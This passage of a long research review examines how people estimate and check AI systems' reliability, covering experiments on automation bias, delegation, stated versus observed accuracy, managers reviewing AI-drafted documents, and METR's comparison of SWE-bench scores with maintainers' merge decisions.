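where α sets how much mistakes matter. Someone who hands over a task whenever success seems more likely than not has an α of 1, and someone who insists on 99 percent confidence has an α of 99. The researchers then divide by the highest total the model could have reached, so that scores run from 0 to 1. GPT-4, the strongest model, came first at the 50 percent threshold with 0.569, and was still first at 90 percent. At 99 percent it came last, with 0.379. The top score there was 0.392, for a small and much weaker model named Alpaca.

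That reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. All eight scores at the 99 percent threshold lie within 0.013 of each other, they rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs came from BERT rather than live respondents. The measure also barely rewards a model for making fewer mistakes. With α at 99, the score is nearly equal to the average doubt that people feel about the questions a model goes on to get wrong. People would give GPT-4 about a 62 percent chance of being right on the questions it failed, compared with 61 percent for Alpaca. The evidence suggests that people were no better at anticipating the failures of a strong model than those of a weak one, which is a problem for anyone deciding which jobs to hand over, but it doesn't really show that people would get worse results from GPT-4.

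Other experiments point to the same habit. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) calls it human projection, the belief that whatever makes a task hard for people makes it hard for AI. Its lab experiments used mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its answers, even after seeing many results. This mistake can lead people to adopt a system too readily or not readily enough, depending on whether it fails at tasks that look easy or succeeds at tasks that look hard. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Those participants tended to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves.

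People carry beliefs about an AI system's accuracy from one task to another, even when the tasks have little in common. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose an executive expects an agent to be 90 percent accurate, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten cases. If the agent then gets only five of the next ten right, Bayes' rule would lower the estimate to 70 percent, but at half the rate it would fall only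 to 80 percent. Updating this slowly would also keep a sceptic too pessimistic about a good agent.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Many decision-makers first judge an AI system by a stated accuracy figure, such as a vendor's statement that its agent is 95 percent accurate. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how much such a figure affects people's trust, and whether it still does after they have seen the system at work.

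In the first experiment, 1,994 American online workers predicted whether one person would want to see the other again after each of forty real speed dates. For each date, they made a guess, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Some had heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others had heard that it was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent on a large set of earlier dates. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions on the forty dates. After twenty dates, participants saw how many they had got right and that the model had been right 80 percent of the time.

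People who were told the model had high accuracy switched to its answer more often, although everyone saw the same predictions. The stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in switching in the first half and 1.4 percent in the second. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, though the stakes were far lower than in most real deployments.

A second experiment, with 757 people, varied the model's accuracy in the first half. When it got only 55 percent right, the researchers could no longer detect any difference between people who had heard 60 percent and people who had heard 90 percent. But when it got all twenty right, those who had heard 60 percent still followed it less. They did so despite excellent evidence that the figure was misleading for these dates, since a model that is right 60 percent of the time has less than a 1 in 25,000 chance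 of getting twenty in a row. A modest benchmark score could similarly make a distant decision-maker undertrust an agent that does very well on the airline's own cases.

The third experiment comes closest to testing the effect of curated output, although it didn't hide any of the model's failures. Another 1,042 people saw a model that was right 55, 80 or 100 percent of the time in the first half. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions, and 80 percent of them were right. The better the model's early record, the more people followed its later predictions, whether they had been told it was 50 or 90 percent accurate. A direct test of curation would show one group an agent's best outputs and another group a random sample, then ask both to estimate the agent's success rate. Such an experiment is hard to find, even among those published in 2025 and 2026, so the evidence for how curated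 output affects people's estimates is still mostly arithmetic and cases.

The accuracy that participants "observed" was a second summary figure. They got no feedback on individual dates, but the screen in the middle of the experiment showed them the model's accuracy on the cases they had handled themselves. Yin and colleagues' further analysis suggests that people compared this figure with their own score and trusted the model more if it had scored higher, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. An executive who has never worked on the refunds desk has no score of their own to compare with the model's.

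People may have been right to discount the stated figure, because a system can do worse in an organisation than on the data its makers used for testing, and local results are the only evidence of that. But twenty cases are too few to distinguish a real drop from bad luck. A model that is really 90 percent accurate has about a 13 percent chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of twenty, so a result of 80 percent is weak evidence against the stated figure.

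### Description and experience

Research on the difference between reading about failure rates and experiencing failures began with gambling experiments. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options with different payoffs. Half of them read the payoffs and probabilities, which the researchers call a decision from description. The other half made a decision from experience, in which they saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to sample the payoffs before choosing one for real money.

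In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who learned by sampling. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. In each problem, the difference was consistent with people giving a rare event too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn by trying.

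People stopped sampling early, which explains much of this result. They typically pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button, and seven presses have a 48 percent chance of missing a loss that comes up one time in ten. Across the problems, 78 percent of participants saw the rare event less often than its true probability implies.

This suggests that hands-on use may not cure optimism. Suppose the airline's agent makes a serious error in 2 percent of cases, and a hundred executives each try it on 15 requests. About 74 of them will see no errors. The other 26 will see at least one in 15, which suggests an error rate more than three times the true one. Their average observed error rate across the whole group would be about right, but most executives would come away too optimistic, perhaps more so than a colleague who had only read "2 percent" in a report.

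An employee who checks a hundred cases a week will soon see that error, but even close users can miss rarer failures. If the agent sends a large payment to the wrong person once in 10,000 cases, someone who checks 5,000 cases a year has a 61 percent chance of not seeing it happen that year. Hertwig and colleagues describe something similar with vaccines. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination. Doctors know the same figure but have mostly seen children who were fine, so they and the parents may disagree about the risk. When failures are very rare and very bad, a distant reader of a report may well give the risk more weight than a close user does.

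Researchers dispute how much of this is psychological. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, recount that Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the gap comes from sampling error, since people can hardly give proper weight to something they haven't seen. Barron and Ursino looked for underweighting that sampling error wouldn't explain. If small samples are the whole problem, a longer log of cases will fix it. But if people also discount rare events they have seen, even the employee who once caught a misdirected payment may come to treat it as a fluke.

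These students were judging monetary gambles, so applying the results to AI agents is a considerable extrapolation. Their task was also easier in one respect, because they saw the result of every button press immediately. People often can't see an agent's mistakes unless they already know the right answer.

### Knowing which answers were wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn how accurate an assistant is without being told the right answers. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue always for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in some versions of the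 experiment but not in others.

With that feedback, participants went along with the consistently helpful model 67 percent of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21 percent of the time. Without it, they went along with the helpful model 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, so even after five conversations they could not tell which kind they were talking to. Participants' reliance also started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

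The experiment separates using an assistant from learning whether its answers are right, which usually happen together in hands-on use. Everyone used the assistant and saw unselected results, but only the people who learned the right answers could use those results to judge its accuracy. An executive who spends an afternoon with the airline's agent without knowing the fare rules is in the same position as the group that got no feedback. However, the questions were deliberately hard. Students in a trial run got 47 percent of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. People can presumably learn more from an assistant's mistakes when they understand the work.

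When people do find out the correct answer, surprising results seem to change their beliefs most. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a learning model to people who received feedback on an AI that stated its confidence. When the AI was overconfident, the learning rate for general trust in it, which measures how far a single result shifts that trust, was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. When the AI was underconfident, the rate was 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one, so errors don't always count for more than successes. Someone who has heard great things about an agent may lose trust in it quickly after a few confident mistakes, and a doubter may gain trust just as quickly after some unexpected successes.

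### Experience, correction and literacy

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), closeness to AI did not simply make people more accurate. Participants with more AI experience did not both reject bad advice more often and accept good advice more often. The 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases, and participants did not learn the outcomes along the way.

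Participants with AI experience were less influenced by the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they abandoned the correct answer 32.3 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for those without AI experience. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they accepted the correction 47.1 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent.

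*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they distinguish its good advice from its bad. By that distinction, the experienced participants differed mostly in following the AI less often. They may also have been a little better at telling good advice from bad, since they accepted good advice 15 percentage points more often than bad, compared with 11 for the others, but this made almost no difference to the results. The overall switching rates imply that the AI was right in about 64 percent of disagreements. If that holds for both groups, each reached the correct answer in roughly 54 or 55 percent of those cases and would have done better by always following the AI.

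Spillner and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive, and the overall effect of AI experience on switching was not statistically significant. Much of the gap came from one version of the system, which explained its suggestions in a paragraph of text. Those paragraphs persuaded inexperienced people 76.7 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong. For experienced people, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 percent. So experience may mainly help people resist fluent writing, which is the form most current AI systems' mistakes take. Participants also reported their own experience, and people who seek out AI may differ from others in ways unrelated to using it.

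Correcting a system's mistakes, as the airline's employee does every week, may itself make people think the system is less accurate. In Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, 153 online workers looked at 90 photographs in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. One group only marked each result as right or wrong, while the other also fixed the boxes and believed that the system would learn from the corrections. Both groups saw mistakes in 18 of the photographs, but the people who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when its accuracy rose from round to round. The researchers suspect that the effort of fixing the mistakes made them easier to remember than the successes.

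If so, some practitioners are too pessimistic about the systems they look after. But the effect looks less certain in the same team's follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). The abstract repeats that corrections lowered perceived accuracy and trust on the face task. In the detailed results for 107 people, however, the effect on perceived accuracy has a p-value of 0.050, which the researchers count as not significant, and they found no significant effect on trust. People who made corrections did say more often that the system had got worse. The follow-up is not an independent replication, because it reuses some of the 2020 data and adds two new groups.

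Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, replaced the photographs with textbook passages that a system sorted into history or computer science. Some participants corrected its list of the words that mattered most to each decision, but this had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy or trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed from those with photographs because a box is either around a face or not, whereas the choice of important words is partly a matter of opinion, so changing it feels like teaching the system rather than fixing its mistakes. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways, including how much explanation the system gave.

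The researchers also found, without looking for it, that familiarity alone changed people's estimates of the system's accuracy. This may be their most useful finding on the question of distance. Accuracy stayed at 80 percent throughout all three of the newer experiments, but people's estimates fell between the first round and the last in the face task and rose in the text tasks, whether or not people were making corrections. The researchers suggest that obvious errors reduce trust, while errors that are open to interpretation let people come to accept the system's way of doing things. Long experience with an agent could therefore bias a practitioner's judgment in either direction, depending on how obvious the agent's mistakes are.

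General knowledge of AI has a similarly mixed effect. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across several studies that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. They propose that this is because such people are more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. The link is weaker for tasks that don't seem to require those qualities. Differences in people's views of AI's capability do not explain the link.

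People can be willing to use a system without expecting it to be highly accurate. When Biswas and colleagues asked people how accurate they expected the simulated assistant to be, before they had seen it do anything, those with more AI literacy gave higher figures. An executive who knows little about AI may therefore be keen to use the airline's agent without overestimating its success rate. In that case, showing them the employee's ten errors in a hundred would correct a belief that wasn't the reason for their decision.

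## Experiments on automation bias, from operators to executives

People can also accept an AI system's mistakes because they didn't check its output, even if they have no firm belief about its accuracy. Psychologists were studying this in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Some of their subjects were trained pilots, so the research also tests whether closeness to the work protects people from accepting such mistakes.

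By then, cockpit computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised "glass-cockpit" aircraft fly scenarios that gave them chances to rely on the automation when they shouldn't. The researchers distinguished two errors that can result from automation bias, which is relying on a system without adequate checking. An omission error is missing a problem because the system gave no warning. A commission error is following the system's advice when it is wrong. At the airline, the employee makes an omission error by letting through a refund to the wrong passenger because the agent didn't flag it as doubtful. The employee makes a commission error by approving that refund on the agent's recommendation without looking at the booking.

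Making the pilots more accountable for their performance did not significantly affect it. But Mosier and colleagues found afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues, and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. The pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A practitioner explaining a missed error may also sincerely misremember what they saw, so even an account from someone who works directly with the system needs checking against the records.

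Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an early experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and a NASA colleague put 80 student volunteers, rather than pilots, on a basic flight simulator. The half who flew with an automated aid responded to problems much less often than those who relied only on their instruments. *Automation*, a report on a similar comparison, concludes that omission errors come from having the aid and not from a general tendency toward complacency, since people without it did better on the same events. But the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly.

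An aid can therefore be worth having despite the bias. Suppose an automatic alert raises the share of problems that staff handle correctly by 5 percentage points when it works, and lowers it by 40 points when it fails. If all mistakes are equally serious, staff do better with the alert as long as it fails on fewer than one problem in nine.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained much of it by how people divide their attention. People monitor an automated system too little when they also have manual tasks, because the two compete for attention. A clerk with forty refunds waiting and a ringing phone may therefore be more likely to miss the system's mistakes than an executive reviewing a single refund.

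Psychologists call this lack of monitoring complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, it occurs in both experts and novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. When one team varied a system's reliability, people caught more of its failures if it failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. If the airline's agent improved from ten errors in a hundred cases to one in a thousand, the employee would encounter one error every ten weeks instead of about two a day, and would probably get worse at spotting them.

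These errors complicate the idea that overtrust comes from distance. The pilots made them despite having the hands-on use and expertise that the airline's executive lacks, and daily work with a good system creates the conditions for such errors. But a study of pilots alone can't show whether untrained people would have done worse. That requires comparing people with different amounts of experience on the same task.

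### Experience with AI and reliance on its advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) made such a comparison in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

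Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about the right amount.

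The right-hand side of that curve is less certain than it looks. The published equation gives 16 percent only for a perfect background score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 it gives about 19 percent, nearly the same as for people with the least background. The evidence for a hump in the middle is stronger, but the hump is only about five percentage points high. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

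Still, the shape of Horowitz and Kahn's result resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough, where doubt is lowest at a middle distance. MacKenzie attributed the trough to commitment to a programme, but Horowitz and Kahn's participants had no stake in the aircraft task, so perhaps a little knowledge can produce a similar pattern without commitment. The study's score also measures a different kind of closeness, general acquaintance with AI, and no participant had worked with this particular system before.

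*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and this time counted mistakes. It compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. The denominators include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

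The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the aid's description mentioned extensive testing as when it said that testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference to the public. In this experiment, the description did not predict whether a given recommendation was right, but it is sensible to ask about a real system's testing record.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. In their regression, a person's AI background did not predict how often they followed wrong advice, which gives little support to the AI part of this explanation. Practice scores didn't predict it either, even though the cadets got 77 percent right in practice and the public only 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Timing may also explain the advantage, because the public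 took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in May 2025, after two years of news stories about chatbots making things up.

The experiment is better evidence about overtrust than undertrust. Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that count probably includes trials in which the person's first answer already matched the advice, leaving them nothing to change. Otherwise, people would have rejected about nine out of ten correct recommendations, since only about half of all recommendations were correct.

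Military operators have trusted automated systems both too much and too little with lives at stake. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries, and crews' habit of deferring to those systems, contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues illustrate undertrust with the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

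### Doctors who had taken a course in AI

Diagnosis takes years to learn, not the few minutes needed to recognise an aircraft's tail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025 with doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had deliberately inserted clinically significant mistakes.

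About 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The doctors who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Their medical expertise, AI training and freedom to ignore ChatGPT did not fully protect them.

The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Doctors without it might have done even worse. The trial also compared doctors given bad advice with doctors given good advice, and had no group working unaided. Some of the difference may come from good suggestions helping one group, and the rest from bad suggestions misleading the other. An airline would have the same difficulty measuring the harm done by a faulty AI agent if it compared staff using that agent only with staff using a perfect one.

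### Executives forecasting a share price

The participants in all these experiments did operators' work. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, studied people more like those who approve AI systems. They showed about 300 managers and executives a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and asked each to privately forecast the price a month later. They then randomly assigned some to discuss the forecast in small groups and the rest to consult ChatGPT alone, and asked for a second forecast.

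The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to each other lowered theirs by about $2.20, according to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. When the month was up, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than its first, and the discussion group's proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. (They may just have copied a figure from the screen.)

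The researchers offer several explanations. Nvidia's shares had been rising, and ChatGPT probably led people to assume they would keep rising. ChatGPT's detailed and confident answers impressed many executives. People in the discussion groups heard other opinions and didn't want to look naive, so they moderated their forecasts.

The finding about accuracy is weaker than a sample of 300 suggests, because everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month and so there was only one outcome. If the price had jumped, the ChatGPT group would probably have looked more accurate after the same conversations. The difference in optimism doesn't depend on what the price did, but it also comes from one stock with a famous run of gains, and from a 2025 version of ChatGPT without live market data.

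The experiment also provides little evidence about distance, because the executives used ChatGPT themselves and were not compared with analysts who forecast share prices for a living. It isn't a clean case of automation bias either, because nobody could have checked a forecast against the right answer at the time. It does show that executives' forecasts can move in opposite directions depending on whether they consult a chatbot or one another, and the researchers recommend doing both.

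### Calling an agent an employee

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of how managers check AI work. It surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, two-thirds of them directors, vice-presidents or executives, and 23 percent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. Krass recounts in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager's company had an agent called Kevin, and that when something went wrong, people there would ask why Kevin had made a mistake.

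In the experiment, 813 of these managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, either budgets or job descriptions, that contained deliberate errors. Some read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same in each case.

Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to how well managers checked the drafts. Managers who read about an AI tool caught only about 41 percent of the errors, and those who thought a person had written the drafts did no better. The time limit was tight, but these managers review documents as part of their jobs. Human sign-off may be a much weaker safeguard than the executives who require it think.

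The label did matter to managers whose organisations already had AI agents on the organisation chart. Their accuracy score, which counts both missed errors and false alarms, was 16 percent lower when the drafts were labelled as the work of an AI employee rather than an AI tool. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. These managers used AI more than others did, and more of them said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly. Their familiarity with AI did not prevent the drop in accuracy, and their descriptions of their own habits were a poor guide to how they would review the drafts.

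Wiles and colleagues paid managers for requesting a second review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught more. Among managers with AI agents on the chart, requests rose by 22 percentage points, from a base of 50 percent, when the label said "AI employee". These managers also checked less well, so more of their requests were justified. An organisation with careful second reviewers might lose little, but one whose second reviewers also assumed somebody else was checking would lose more.

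The result needs replication. Organisations choose whether to put AI on a chart, so their managers may differ in other ways, although the researchers found that none of company size, industry or AI use produced the same pattern. The group is also small, probably fewer than 200 people divided between three labels.

A summary can easily leave out these qualifications. Three of the four researchers worked for the Boston Consulting Group's research institute. On its web page about Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, the firm reports that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but does not mention that the average effect was close to zero. An executive who read only that page would be more confident in the finding than the researchers were, much as Collins and Evans would expect.

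### Failing to check and misjudging the failure rate

The managers who checked ALEX-3's work less carefully were not significantly more confident about signing it off. "It's not that they necessarily think it's so good," Wiles told Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. They had stopped regarding the checking as their job. Failing to check an output is a different error from misjudging how often a system fails, and most experiments on automation bias measure only the failure to check.

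Someone can know an AI system's exact failure rate and still not check its work. Suppose it takes the airline's employee five minutes to check a refund, and a wrong refund costs the airline $100 on average. If one refund in ten is wrong, skipping the check costs the airline an average of $10 per case, which is more than five minutes of most clerks' time would cost. But the airline bears that cost, while the employee has a queue to clear. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which workers rationally delegate too much and check too little, without any psychological bias, because their incentives differ from the organisation's. In this model, two workers who differ only slightly in how well they can check may behave very differently.

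An executive can also do the opposite, overestimating the agent's success rate but insisting on a check of every refund because the auditors require it. The executive also has considerable control over whether the employee checks, since the airline's management decides how many refunds the employee must clear in an hour. Kahn and colleagues similarly point out that if a military's procedures told its personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserved, the fault would lie with senior decisions, not with an individual operator's bias.

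The two errors sometimes occur together. *Delegation and Verification under AI* leaves out psychological bias, but *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours, who rarely or never see a failure, tend both to trust the system too much and to underestimate the chance that it will fail.

With a less reliable system, poor checking can produce the same false impression. Suppose the agent makes ten mistakes in every hundred refunds and the employee catches 41 percent of them, as the managers in Wiles's experiment did. The records will show about four mistakes, and about six will reach customers. Unless those customers complain, both the employee and the executive may conclude that the agent is 96 percent reliable, which makes careful checking seem even less worthwhile. The airline could measure how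 many mistakes the employee catches by adding some refunds it knows to be wrong to the employee's queue and counting how many the employee flags.

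## Benchmark scores compared with work that practitioners accept

Before an organisation has its own records, its decision-makers often judge an AI agent by benchmark scores. The airline's executive may read that an agent scored 80 percent on a public test and expect it to get about 80 percent of the airline's work right. The size of the error depends partly on how the testers produced the score.

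SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming agents, shows how benchmark scores usually work. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a reported fault that a programmer has since fixed. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. A program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, to check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. The fix counts as a success only if it passes every test. The headline score is the percentage of problems the agent solves, often from a single attempt at each.

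Like any average success rate, that percentage is a poor measure of reliability. It also omits anything the tests don't check. A fix can pass every test and still be too convoluted for anyone to want to maintain. In open-source projects, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it. They know the code well and have to maintain whatever they merge, so they judge changes from about as close to the work as anyone can.

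### Would a maintainer merge it?

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the automated score with maintainers' decisions. It asked four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 changes that five AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written for 95 of the SWE-bench problems. All but 31 of the changes had already passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change, and METR asked them to treat each one much as they would an ordinary contribution.

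METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, which shows how much these decisions vary from one reviewer or occasion to the next. METR used 68 percent as its baseline, so if the maintainers would merge 34 percent of an agent's fixes, the agent gets an adjusted score of 50 percent.

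Even on this more generous scale, the merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. METR's figures imply that the agents averaged about 58 percent on the tests and 33 percent in the maintainers' reviews. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The gap is real, but the 24-point estimate is imprecise because it relies on a small sample of 47 human fixes. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 80 percent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. Without any adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

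Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. This second group of rejections partly reflects a disagreement about standards, like the one between Sundberg's modellers and field researchers. An executive who only wants the fault gone might be happy with a fix that a maintainer finds too messy to keep. But METR also tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 percent of the human fixes met that looser standard, and the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the automated tests.

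METR found only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The merge rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the difference mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out. In one of the three projects, the trend went the other way.

METR's most important caution is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor who submits a messy fix normally gets comments and improves it. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable changes, and it suspects that better instructions would remove many of the problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers were looking at old problems without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human fixes. But METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which helped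 the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and much better programming models have since replaced it.

An executive who took a score of 60 percent to mean that engineers could use 60 percent of the agent's fixes unchanged would therefore have been much too optimistic. But the rejected changes weren't all worthless, since an engineer could have made many of them acceptable with a few comments. How much time that saves is a separate question, and METR thinks its result makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed experienced developers in its early 2025 trial.

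Benchmark makers have started to score whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change. Cognition, the company behind Devin, launched one such benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, in October 2026. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on it, the best result in its comparison. This score and METR's 33 percent can't be compared to measure progress, because the tasks and grading differ. But a far stronger model than any METR tested still fails to meet a maintainer's standard about half the time on this benchmark. Both companies sell coding agents, but neither has an obvious reason to publicise a score that low unless it thinks the test is worth having.

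### Ninety percent on every task

Maintainers still judge only one attempt at each problem, so their verdicts can't distinguish the erratic agent from the patchy one in the earlier example. Rabanser and colleagues use a consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task. The erratic agent, with a 90 percent chance of success on every task, scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64, while the patchy one scores 1.

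In practice, the erratic agent would average about 0.71 over many tasks, somewhat better than 0.64, because with only five runs per task it has a 59 percent chance of getting all five right and earning a perfect score on that task. An earlier version of the formula would have scored the same agent too low, at an average of 0.59. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that this version gave zero to every task with mixed results, until four outside readers pointed out the mistake. The tracker defends the new formula as a description of the runs the researchers observed, which is reasonable, but a buyer wants to know how the agent will perform in future runs.

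Rabanser and colleagues' main finding, that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, also depends on the scale. On the tracker, the least accurate of the 15 agents completes 17 percent of its tasks and has an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most reliable agent completes 75 percent and has a reliability of 0.87. The difference in reliability looks small because the weaker agent gets credit for failing consistently and for doing no worse when its tools break than when they work, so its score is already high. But the stronger agent's shortfall from a perfect reliability of 1 is more than 50 percent smaller, and its task failure rate is about 70 percent lower. Reliability still lags behind accuracy by this measure, but the gap is narrower.

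The components are more informative than the total:

| | Least accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 17% | 75% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Most of the difference comes from predictability. This fits the improvement in calibration over the two years, but an agent whose confidence is nearly always high will also score better on predictability if it is right more often.

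Suppose the executive proposes that the agent handle refunds alone when it is confident and pass the rest to the employee. This requires good discrimination as well as good calibration. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, and on the airline benchmark most agents' ratings were almost useless for picking out failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Many of the more sophisticated ways of estimating confidence require access to the model's internals, which customers of the leading companies don't have.

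GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models tested, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. As of late November 2026, the tracker did not yet cover GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so buyers can't use it to judge how consistent the best current models are.

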